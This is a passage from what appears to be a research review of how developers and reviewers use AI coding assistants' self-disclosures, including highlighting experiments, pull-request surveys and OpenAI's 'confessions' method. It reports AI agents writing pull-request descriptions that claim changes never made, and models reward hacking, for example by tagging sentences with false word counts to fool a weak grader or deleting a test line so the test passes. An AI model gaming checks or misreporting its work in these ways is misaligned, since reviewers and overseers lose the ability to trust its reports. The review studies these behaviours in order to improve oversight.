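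Programmers' confidence is also a poor guide to how much checking they do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey of more than 450 researchers who write code with AI. Their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's code was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It correlated with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). If an AI's admissions of error made people trust it more, they might feel that they were checking its code well without checking any more of it.

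### Two warnings from Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues also recorded two cases in which Copilot pointed out weaknesses in the code. One developer told it to act as a security expert and write the connection function. Its code accepted any server's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server, but Copilot added a note to replace that part before real use. The developer asked Copilot to double-check the security, and Copilot fixed the problem. Another developer had a working Gmail program and asked Copilot for a security review. Copilot recommended several changes, including storing credentials securely, and the developer ended the task without making any of them.

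These two cases show that a developer may ask for a disclosure, receive a correct one and still leave the code as it is, but they can't show how often developers act on such warnings. Nobody knows whether the developer who left the code unchanged thought the advice was unnecessary for an experiment or just wanted to finish.

After the experiment, the researchers added a request for a security review to the end of 38 developers' chats, to see what Copilot would have found. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified connection standards. It was less thorough when the code failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate. It added the check in 42% of these cases and mentioned the problem in 45% of the rest, so it did neither in about a third of them.

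For the Gmail task, Copilot consistently recommended protecting passwords and access tokens, but gave no advice about three other protections that every program lacked. A developer who followed all of its advice and assumed the review was complete would still have had an insecure program. Because the advice was sound, developers might have been less likely to suspect that anything was missing.

### Two ways to highlight doubt

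An assistant could mark doubtful code as it writes, whereas a general security review comes late and covers the whole program. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) argues that always presenting a single best suggestion encourages developers to be as confident in code that affects security as in routine code. It recommends that assistants flag their assumptions where misplaced trust would do the most harm.

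The experiment closest to a test of self-disclosure in code used highlights. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three short Python programs that Codex had written. Each program contained errors, and participants had up to ten minutes per program and a set of automatic tests to run. They saw one program without highlights and one with each of two kinds of highlight, in random order.

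The first kind marked improbable tokens. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. A low probability means the model could easily have written something else, though what it wrote may be just as good. In the shipping function from the section on static analysis, a model might give the name `shippingFee` a low probability because `deliveryCost` would also fit, but give a high probability to the `>` that should have been `>=`. The highlight would then mark the harmless name and miss the bug.

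The second kind of highlighting marked tokens that people were likely to change. To predict these, the researchers had six other programmers correct each of the same Codex programs, then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. The two methods marked almost the same total number of characters (205 and 203), so neither had the advantage of marking more.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
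|---|---|---|---|
| Time per program (mean) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed (mean) | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added (mean) | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | none highlighted | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

Highlighting tokens likely to be edited made people significantly faster than highlighting improbable tokens, though the gain over no highlights was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.066). People also added fewer characters than with no highlights and concentrated their changes on the marked places. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit on any measure, and one participant called those highlights "noise" and ignored them.

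These results are discouraging for self-disclosure. Marking improbable tokens, which reflects the model's own uncertainty, did not help. The highlights that helped were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs, and no assistant would have those for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe these highlights as a best case and suggest that companies could train a general version on records of how users edit AI-written code. But programmers rarely correct the types of bugs they rarely notice, so such a tool would learn to leave those bugs unmarked.

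### Errors outside the highlights

In interviews after the tasks, several participants said they took the lack of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". This is the most direct evidence so far that programmers may treat the lack of a warning as a guarantee that code is correct.

The editing figures are based on a misleading comparison, though they seem to support the same conclusion. With likely edits highlighted, people left 87% of the other tokens unchanged, compared with 79% of tokens in programs with no highlights, a highly significant difference. But the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. A fair comparison would exclude those tokens from both figures.

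The published numbers allow a rough correction. People with these highlights left 75.3% of all tokens unchanged, made up of 35.3% of the highlighted ones and 87.1% of the others. About 23% of the tokens must therefore have been highlighted. Without highlights, people left 53.5% of those same tokens unchanged. If *x* is the share of the remaining tokens that they left unchanged, then

0.23 × 53.5% + 0.77 × *x* = 79.3%

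which gives an *x* of about 87%. So people changed the unmarked code about as often with the highlights as without them. The calculation assumes the same mix of programs in both conditions, which was roughly true. It also counts every edit, useful or not, so it can't show whether people found fewer errors in the unmarked code.

One of the programs provides more direct evidence. It converted numbers to base 7 and added an unwanted zero to each result. The zero was the only thing highlighted as a likely edit, and deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted code with this remaining bug, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven who saw no highlights.

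These numbers are too small to show a difference. They are also hard to compare, because only participants who got the program to pass the tests could make this mistake, and people with the better highlights generally got further. Among those who made the mistake, people with the better highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance but draw no conclusion from it.

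Highlighting also could not have marked the remaining bug, because the program lacked the code to handle the unusual case. Many serious defects are omissions like this, including missing permission checks. The researchers suggest putting notes in the margin where something may be missing. A written disclosure, for example that the function does not handle negative numbers, could serve the same purpose.

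Not everyone became less suspicious of unmarked code. One participant reasoned that if a marked token was wrong, the whole function might be wrong, since later lines depended on it, and found it "kind of weird" that the AI was highlighting its own mistakes. Another thought an AI shouldn't show code it knows is incorrect. Admitting an error can therefore make some people doubt more than the error itself, as the earlier comparison with mammography suggested. The interviews don't show how common this reaction is or whether it led anyone to find another bug.

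### Highlights that come with alternatives

Participants in that experiment often wanted to know why a token was doubtful and what they should do about it. The code assistant HiLDe (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tries to provide both kinds of information. It marks a decision that the model could have made differently, lists the alternatives and explains how each would change the program. For example, if the model has used a fast method to protect passwords, HiLDe can highlight that choice and offer a slower method that is harder for attackers to break.

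HiLDe combines the model's probabilities with a second model's ratings of how much each alternative would matter, and it highlights only the handful of places where the choice seems important. It needs the ratings because the probabilities are often split between trivial alternatives, such as different names, and can be very high for an unsafe library function that was common in the training data. Both problems fit the earlier results.

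Anaya González and colleagues tested HiLDe with 18 programmers, most of them graduate students. Each did some security-related tasks with HiLDe and others with an ordinary code assistant. With HiLDe, they produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities and caught and corrected significantly more.

This is the best evidence that disclosing doubt can improve code, but the researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, so there were many vulnerabilities to find. HiLDe also combined highlights, alternatives and explanations, and the alternatives may account for most of the improvement because they let people select a safer version with a key press. As the break-even formula shows, the total number of vulnerabilities could also have fallen even if people overlooked more of those in unmarked code.

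### Rejecting more, or rejecting better

Warnings can reduce the number of wrong suggestions that programmers accept simply by making them equally suspicious of all code, which also leads them to reject more good suggestions. The studies that separate these effects most clearly come from outside programming, so they are only analogies.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and then answered again. Some saw the advice alone. Others saw it with a general reminder to verify it, with improbable words highlighted, or as hints instead of a direct answer. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

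| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| General reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Improbable words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Hints only | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting made people follow wrong advice 18 points less often and right advice 14 points less often, so it mostly made them more reluctant to follow any advice. Only the general reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. But each person answered just two of these questions, and none of the changes did so in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. People who saw highlights also gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one.

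The success of the general reminder is surprising, because such warnings usually do little. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where an AI tends to fail was more promising, and in one study it helped people detect errors in three fields.

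Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed warning may stop working once people have seen it many times. Their participants saw it in sessions that typically lasted under ten minutes, while a programmer might see the same warning under every suggestion for months. The constant "Verify" reminder in Skitka's simulator had no significant effect.

Blanchard and colleagues also note that nearly all of these studies measure whether people relied on the AI, and few separately measure whether they doubted it or checked its answer. In code review, a programmer may reject a suggestion because of a warning without examining the code, so a lower acceptance rate is not evidence of more careful review.

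Seeing an AI make mistakes can also reduce people's willingness to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell 22%, from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five, while the tool's success rate fell 44%, from nine in ten to five in ten. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The analogy to code review is weak because participants decided whether to use a tool, not how carefully to check its work. Still, a reviewer might also adjust too little when an agent admits many errors, or fail to treat an elementary mistake as a worse sign than a subtle one.

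### Where the doubts fall

Whether the expressions of doubt were in the right places may explain much of the disagreement among these results. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people and a puzzle. In previously recorded games, a person had described a piece, and an AI had chosen one and placed it on a board the person couldn't see. Participants read the AI's message and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece.

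With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell them from right ones any better than chance. In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to messages about choices they knew were wrong. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones, so they were much better at telling the two apart, not just less trusting of the AI.

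No real AI can identify exactly which of its choices are wrong, so the researchers also tried placing the same expressions of doubt according to the AI's own uncertainty. Given one wrong choice and one right one, that uncertainty would be higher for the wrong one about 55% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. Participants took these doubts into account but did not make better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such doubts can do more harm than good.

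Estimates of an AI's uncertainty about its code can be similarly uninformative. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* compares five estimation methods. Those that run the model only once gave estimates weakly related to whether the code was correct, and the confidence that small models stated in words was unreliable. Kaddour's experiment gave a similar result for GPT-5.2-Codex agents.

Errors in code that a model scores as reliable are the most dangerous for a reviewer who assumes that unmarked code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "overconfident failure" for a faulty program that receives a high reliability score, so that a system which filters programs by score may accept it. An assistant that showed warnings only when its score was low would give the programmer no warning about such a program. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty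 in Code Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to estimate more accurately which parts of a program will need changes by going beyond the model's raw probabilities. Better estimates would make the highlights more useful and the unmarked code safer to skim, but a programmer would need to know what share of errors the highlights catch to judge how much safer.

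## How reviewers use an AI agent's account of its own pull request

Programmers can see highlights and warnings while the code is being written, but an agent that works alone usually reports on its work when it has finished, mostly in the pull request description. If a test still fails or the refund process is untested, the reviewer will probably learn it there or not at all.

Some parts of a pull request description are easier to check than others. A reviewer can check "added a test for refunds" against the list of edited files in a few seconds. To check "all tests pass", the reviewer needs a log or has to run the tests again. The reviewer can't confirm "no known issues" from the edited files.

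### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests that five agents had opened in popular open-source projects. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fitted the code:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent edited the kinds of file mentioned in the description, so a description that mentions new tests scores badly if no test file changed. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers set a cutoff of 0.61, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below it, meaning their descriptions were badly inconsistent with the code.

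The researchers classified the faults in 432 descriptions that they had read and judged to be partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. The most common fault, in 45.4% of them, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text. Like the written all-clear in the mammography experiment, a false claim can do more harm than an omission, because the reviewer may believe that a particular job is done.

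Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones they accepted took 3.5 times as long to merge (55.8 hours on average, against 16.0). The figures for individual agents suggest that much of the gap has some cause other than reviewers noticing misleading descriptions and responding with more care.

| Agent | Badly mismatched | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
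|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot wrote 234 of the mismatched pull requests, more than half, and projects accepted only eight of them. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20. Many of the Copilot cases may have been unfinished jobs, and a maintainer can close an empty pull request without catching the agent in a false claim. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains edits and to look for leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

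Mismatched pull requests were still associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the researchers could not control for code quality. An agent that loses track of a task partway through may write both a poor description and poor code, and reviewers may reject the change because of the code. Mismatched pull requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, whereas we would expect more if a bad description made reviewers look harder.

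The merge times are even weaker evidence, since they cover only the 115 mismatched pull requests that projects accepted. The delay was clear only for Codex, whose mismatched pull requests took 38.6 hours to merge, against 5.7 for its others. Copilot's eight mismatched pull requests merged sooner than its others, but eight are too few to be strong evidence. Merge time also includes hours when nobody was looking at the change, so it is a poor measure of reviewers' effort.

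### Mismatches that nobody noticed

The study cannot show how often reviewers believe a false description. When a project accepted a pull request whose description didn't match its code, the reviewer may have missed the mismatch or may have seen it and considered it harmless, and the records look the same in both cases.

The score also misses many mismatches. When the researchers checked it against their own reading of 600 descriptions, it flagged only 55% of those they judged mismatched. Of the descriptions it flagged, they agreed that 74% were mismatched. The mismatched descriptions it missed would have counted as sound in the comparison of acceptance rates.

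Subtle falsehoods are the most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose an agent is asked to fix the shipping function, which wrongly charges for shipping when a customer spends exactly $50. It tidies the function but leaves the `>` that causes the bug, and writes "Orders of $50 or more now ship free." The description is a suitable length, mentions the right kind of file and sounds like a bug fix, so it would probably score well. A reviewer who trusts it will approve the change with the bug still in place.

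Gong and colleagues' figure of 1.7% is much lower than the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, partly because Yang and colleagues counted a report if it had a single unsupported sentence, while Gong and colleagues looked for descriptions that were badly wrong as a whole. Neither figure measures how many known problems agents leave out, because a pull request does not record what the agent ran into. Laboratory tests can measure that because the experimenters know which obstacles they set up.

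### What reviewers say they check

Reviewers say they put less weight on an explanation when an AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. The table shows the share who chose each answer.

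| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often justifies approval** | | |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What to do about a doubt there is no time to resolve** | | |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
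| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| **What is most useful to have at the start** | | |
| A clear statement of intent and limits | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| A summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The fall in reliance on explanations was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but other survey answers are consistent with it. Respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them. For AI-authored changes, understanding the intent from the description fell from an average rank of 3.0 to 4.0, and running the code rose from 6.0 to 4.9. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

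The survey answers about unresolved doubt are the most relevant to self-disclosure. The question concerned a part of the change that was probably correct but that the reviewer could not verify in time. An agent that writes "I am not sure this works when two orders arrive at once" may put a reviewer in that position. If reviewers act as they say they do, they would often block the change until someone had settled the matter. That is a careful response to the admitted doubt, but the survey did not cover whether reviewers would then check the rest of the change more or less closely.

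Teams that want their changes merged quickly may have a reason to prefer agents that admit fewer doubts, because a stated doubt delays the merge.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to draw on the same 239 respondents, so its results are not independent support. It covers an earlier stage, when reviewers decide which pull requests to spend time on. The most common reason for putting off or skipping an AI-authored pull request was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% selected. About half selected a very large, undivided change or missing tests for a change in behaviour.

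Reviewers therefore seem to rely heavily on descriptions when sorting pull requests, even if they give descriptions little weight at approval. A pull request with a clear, specific description may get read when one with a vague description would not. This would help specific descriptions even when they are false, but it could also help honest disclosure, because "I have not tested refunds" is more specific than a paragraph of general assurances.

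The survey also asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. The difference between human and AI authors was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does. When a person had done the refactoring, 52% were likely to accept the claim that behaviour had not changed, compared with 20% when an AI had done it. Few were willing to accept security-sensitive code from either (8% and 5%), so doubts about the AI made the most difference for changes that people would otherwise have accepted on the author's word.

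These results are all self-reported, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Respondents also answered the acceptance question about human authors before the one about AI, which may have encouraged them to give a stricter answer for AI. The researchers invited people by email and on LinkedIn, so the response rate is unknown, and practitioners with strong views about AI code may have been more likely to reply.

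### Fuller descriptions and hurried reviews

A larger survey found that descriptions have improved in one respect while reviews have become less thorough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at one large, unnamed software company. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

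Developers who had reviewed code professionally before AI assistance compared their experience then and now. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
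| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |

The answers suggest that a full description no longer shows that its author understands the change. Writing a good description used to require some understanding of the code, but an AI can now write one for a developer who has hardly read the code. One interviewee recalled asking authors about their choices and being told that the AI had done it that way.

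A heavier review load is a simpler explanation for the less thorough reviews than the fuller descriptions are, since 56% said that keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder and only 22% said it had become easier. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had read a description instead of the code.

Among developers who answered a question about over-reliance on AI tools that review code, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. This worry is about a separate AI reviewer's comments, which may narrow attention, rather than an AI author's admissions about its own code. A worried reviewer might also go back and read more, so the figure does not mean that 46% were reviewing badly. Still, over-reliance was the only severe problem with these tools for which the developers offered no remedy they had found helpful.

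Interviewees disagreed about whether authors should say how they had used AI. One said that knowing an AI had done the whole job "totally changes how you look at the PR", because the reviewer must also ask whether the change is the right one to make. Another said they would check the logic of every condition if told that a person had written the code. A third did not find such statements useful in practice. In the survey, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule requiring authors to explain how they made the change and how well they understand it.

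*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count of 118 popular GitHub projects with AI policies, of which 51% require contributors to disclose AI use. It also cites a study in which projects that adopted such policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. However, those projects may have tightened their reviews in other ways at the same time. Disclosing that an AI wrote the code is also much less informative than disclosing a specific error, such as "this function fails on an empty list", because it doesn't tell the reviewer where to look.

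### Scepticism as opinion and in an experiment

Many practitioners believe that distrust makes reviewers more careful. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to label the claims in them. They used those claims to build a diagram of 26 factors and how practitioners think the factors affect one another.

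Two of the proposed effects work in opposite directions. Scepticism towards AI code makes reviewers read more closely, so they take longer but find more problems, while polished code makes them read less closely because it looks like the work of a competent author. One writer in the sample warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another described reading every line as if it came from an overconfident junior developer.

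These are opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues present their diagram as a theory for others to test. Some of the articles came from companies that sell AI tools, and language models may have written others. But if the theory is right, a tidy list of known issues could make reviewers less careful because it is one more sign of a competent author, even though each admission in it is a reason for scepticism.

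An experiment on security patches shows that scepticism can also change a decision without any new technical evidence. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals and analysed valid responses from 93 people, 79 of them students. Each person studied four real vulnerabilities in Java programs and, for each, chose between a patch written by GPT-4o and one written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that both could fix the vulnerability.

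After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a person had written one patch and an AI the other. They attributed the chosen patch to the AI for half of the choices and to the person for the other half. Participants could then change their choice.

| Label on the patch they had chosen | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
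| AI | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |
| Person | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

The label made students about three times as likely to abandon their choice. It made no apparent difference to the professionals, but with only 28 decisions under each label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect nearly as large as the students'. In 73% of the explanations for the final decision, participants did not comment on who had written the patches.

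Because both patches worked, the experiment could not show whether distrust helps people find defects or only makes them reject more AI code. Rahman and colleagues cite a more encouraging laboratory study of 28 students, in which knowing that an AI had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. Labeling code as AI-written may help more when people have to repair the code than when they only have to choose.

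The reasons people gave for their first choice, before they saw any label, may matter more for self-disclosure. About 45% of the answers mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the patch was to understand. People were much more likely to choose a patch if they felt they understood how it removed the vulnerability, and 82% agreed that the comments in the patches, which were the AI's explanation of its code, had influenced them. The comments did no harm here because the code was sound, but a clear comment on a faulty patch might have been just as persuasive.

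A few participants weighed how well a patch was explained against the quality of its code. One found the better-commented patch easier to follow but chose the other because it seemed more reliable. Another chose a less readable patch because it included a security check that the other lacked. The researchers conclude that people put security first and treat readability as a bonus. That conclusion is based on the reasons participants gave, and only an experiment that included some faulty patches could show how much good comments mislead reviewers.

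### Twice the output and no more reverts

If hurried reviewers were missing many more defects, some should cause problems after the project accepts the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

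Ten months after the order, output per developer had roughly doubled. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger. Automated tools came to review more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid entirely) stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging.

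This is the best evidence against the idea that AI code and overloaded reviewers must lead to many visible failures. It comes from more than two years of real work, including the months when AI wrote most of the code. But the company was unusually well placed, with no limits on AI use, and the researchers regard its gains in output as an upper bound for the industry. The company also didn't assign the tools at random.

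The revert rate could stay steady even if reviewers became less careful, because better code or better automatic checks could make up for the difference. The invented numbers below show how, assuming that reviewers' comments lead to a fix and every change is then merged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective when they reach a human reviewer | 100 | 160 |
| Defects the reviewers find | 50 (50%) | 60 (37.5%) |
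| Defects that get through | 50 | 100 |
| Changes later reverted | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |

The revert rate is 1% in both columns, even though the reviewers have become worse at finding defects. The number of reverts and the number of defects in the product have both doubled. Customers are affected by the total number of defects, so they can have more trouble even when the revert rate is steady.

Reverts also capture only certain kinds of missed defect. A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than correcting it. A change that crashes the login page may be reverted within an hour. But a customer who is overcharged $5 for shipping may never complain, and a security hole can stay in the code for years before anyone finds it. Developers may also prefer a quick correction to a revert, especially when an AI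 can write the correction in minutes. The rate of later fixes should include some of these corrections, but it also misses problems that nobody noticed.

Defects that take a long time to appear may also be missing from the data. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so many of the AI-authored changes had been in use for five months or less.

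The rise in approvals without comment is more direct evidence about reviewers, but it is not conclusive, because someone can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, particularly if an automated reviewer has already raised the obvious points. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where people now write fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code grows. Comments per line would fall even if reviewers spent as many hours as before, because those hours would cover more code.

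Some other field data suggest the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues analysed public GitHub projects and found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. But one study they cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both results can be true, since a project may start to require human review of every agent's change while each review becomes more cursory.

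The comparison with human-written code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the GitHub data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had given the agent its task, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Agents' changes receive more review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. These developers know what they asked for, which should help them spot a missing feature. But they may also have followed the agent's progress through its messages, and so already believe its account when they review the code.

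## How complete AI self-reports are

A reviewer who believes an agent's account needs to know how much it leaves out. AI companies have studied this in laboratory tests.

The most direct work is on a training method called "confessions". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents it as a proof of concept, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which newer models have since replaced.

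### From the answer to the confession

A confession is a second output, separate from the answer that the user asked for. The method works in six steps.

1. The model answers the user's request in the ordinary way.
2. A system message (an instruction from whoever runs the model) asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists all the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met, including unstated ones.
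4. It gives a verdict on each, with its reasons.
5. It lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
6. During training, a second model grades the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the verdicts are and how well the report covers the uncertainties.

The grade affects only the report, so a model that cheated on a task and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

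For the shipping function from the section on static analysis, a confession might list the objectives "orders of $50 or more ship free" and "the function stops if the order is missing". If the model rereads its code and detects that it used `>` instead of `>=`, it should mark the first objective as failed. If it repeats its original mistake when rereading, it will report that it complied.

This format is more informative than a list of known issues because it shows a reviewer which requirements the model considered. If refunds aren't listed, the model may not have considered them. But the report also contains a written all-clear for every objective the model marked as met, and written all-clears seemed to do harm in Patterson and Kunar's mammography experiment. OpenAI tested how accurate the confessions were, but not how people would read them.

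The answer and the confession are rewarded separately, but the same model writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the weights (the numerical settings) that the model also uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make the answers worse. The paper proposes using a small add-on for honest reporting and switching it off while the model does its main task.

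### Why an admission may be the easier option

A model that has learned to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that both graders can be fooled, but they hypothesize that honesty is still the easiest way to earn a high grade for a confession.

One example is a hard programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. In its confession, the model can either deny the trick or explain how it worked. If a denial fools the grader half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time.

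In general, let *p* be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and *q* the chance that it accepts a false denial. With equal rewards for success, training favours honesty when

*p* > *q*

Barak and colleagues expect *p* to be high for two reasons. A model that cheated on purpose already has the evidence, and a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for every possible fault. If an agent writes "I made the refund test pass by deleting its last line", the grader can check that line directly.

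An experiment with word counts supports the argument. The researchers asked a model for texts with set sentence lengths, such as a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, written in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. They deliberately used a weaker model that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the grader missed more and more of the wrong lengths. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

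The result is encouraging because the same weak grader rewarded a trick in one output and honesty in the other. But a wrong word count is unusually easy to confirm once someone points it out. A claim that two simultaneous orders might corrupt the stock records would take the grader much longer to check, so *p* could be lower.

A small reproduction with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, suggests that many wrong reports on this task come from poor checking. Requiring models to number every word before writing the report removed most of the errors. The model also stayed about as honest when its instructions mentioned a demanding reviewer, but its honesty fell to about 3% when they told it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth. The model wrote the bracketed numbers only when prompted, so the reproduction can't show what a model does after discovering the trick by itself.

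### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4% across tests designed to induce misbehaviour. Readers could easily take this to mean that the model concealed 4.4% of its faults, because a false-negative rate usually means the share of real faults that go undetected. *Split Personality Training* refers to the result as "low false negative rates on misbehavior detection".

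OpenAI's explanation of the figure describes something else: "the model not complying with instructions and then not confessing to it". That is the chance of both things happening, out of all answers, good and bad. The accompanying chart also sorts answers into four outcomes, according to whether the model complied and whether it confessed. On this reading, the share of faults that went unreported is

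4.4% / share of answers that were faulty

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, 44 of which have an unreported fault. The last column assumes that the model never reports a fault that isn't there.

| Faulty answers | Faults reported | Share of faults unreported | Risk of a fault if the model confesses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 250 | 206 | 17.6% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 56 | 44% | 4.7% |
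| 50 | 6 | 88% | 4.4% |

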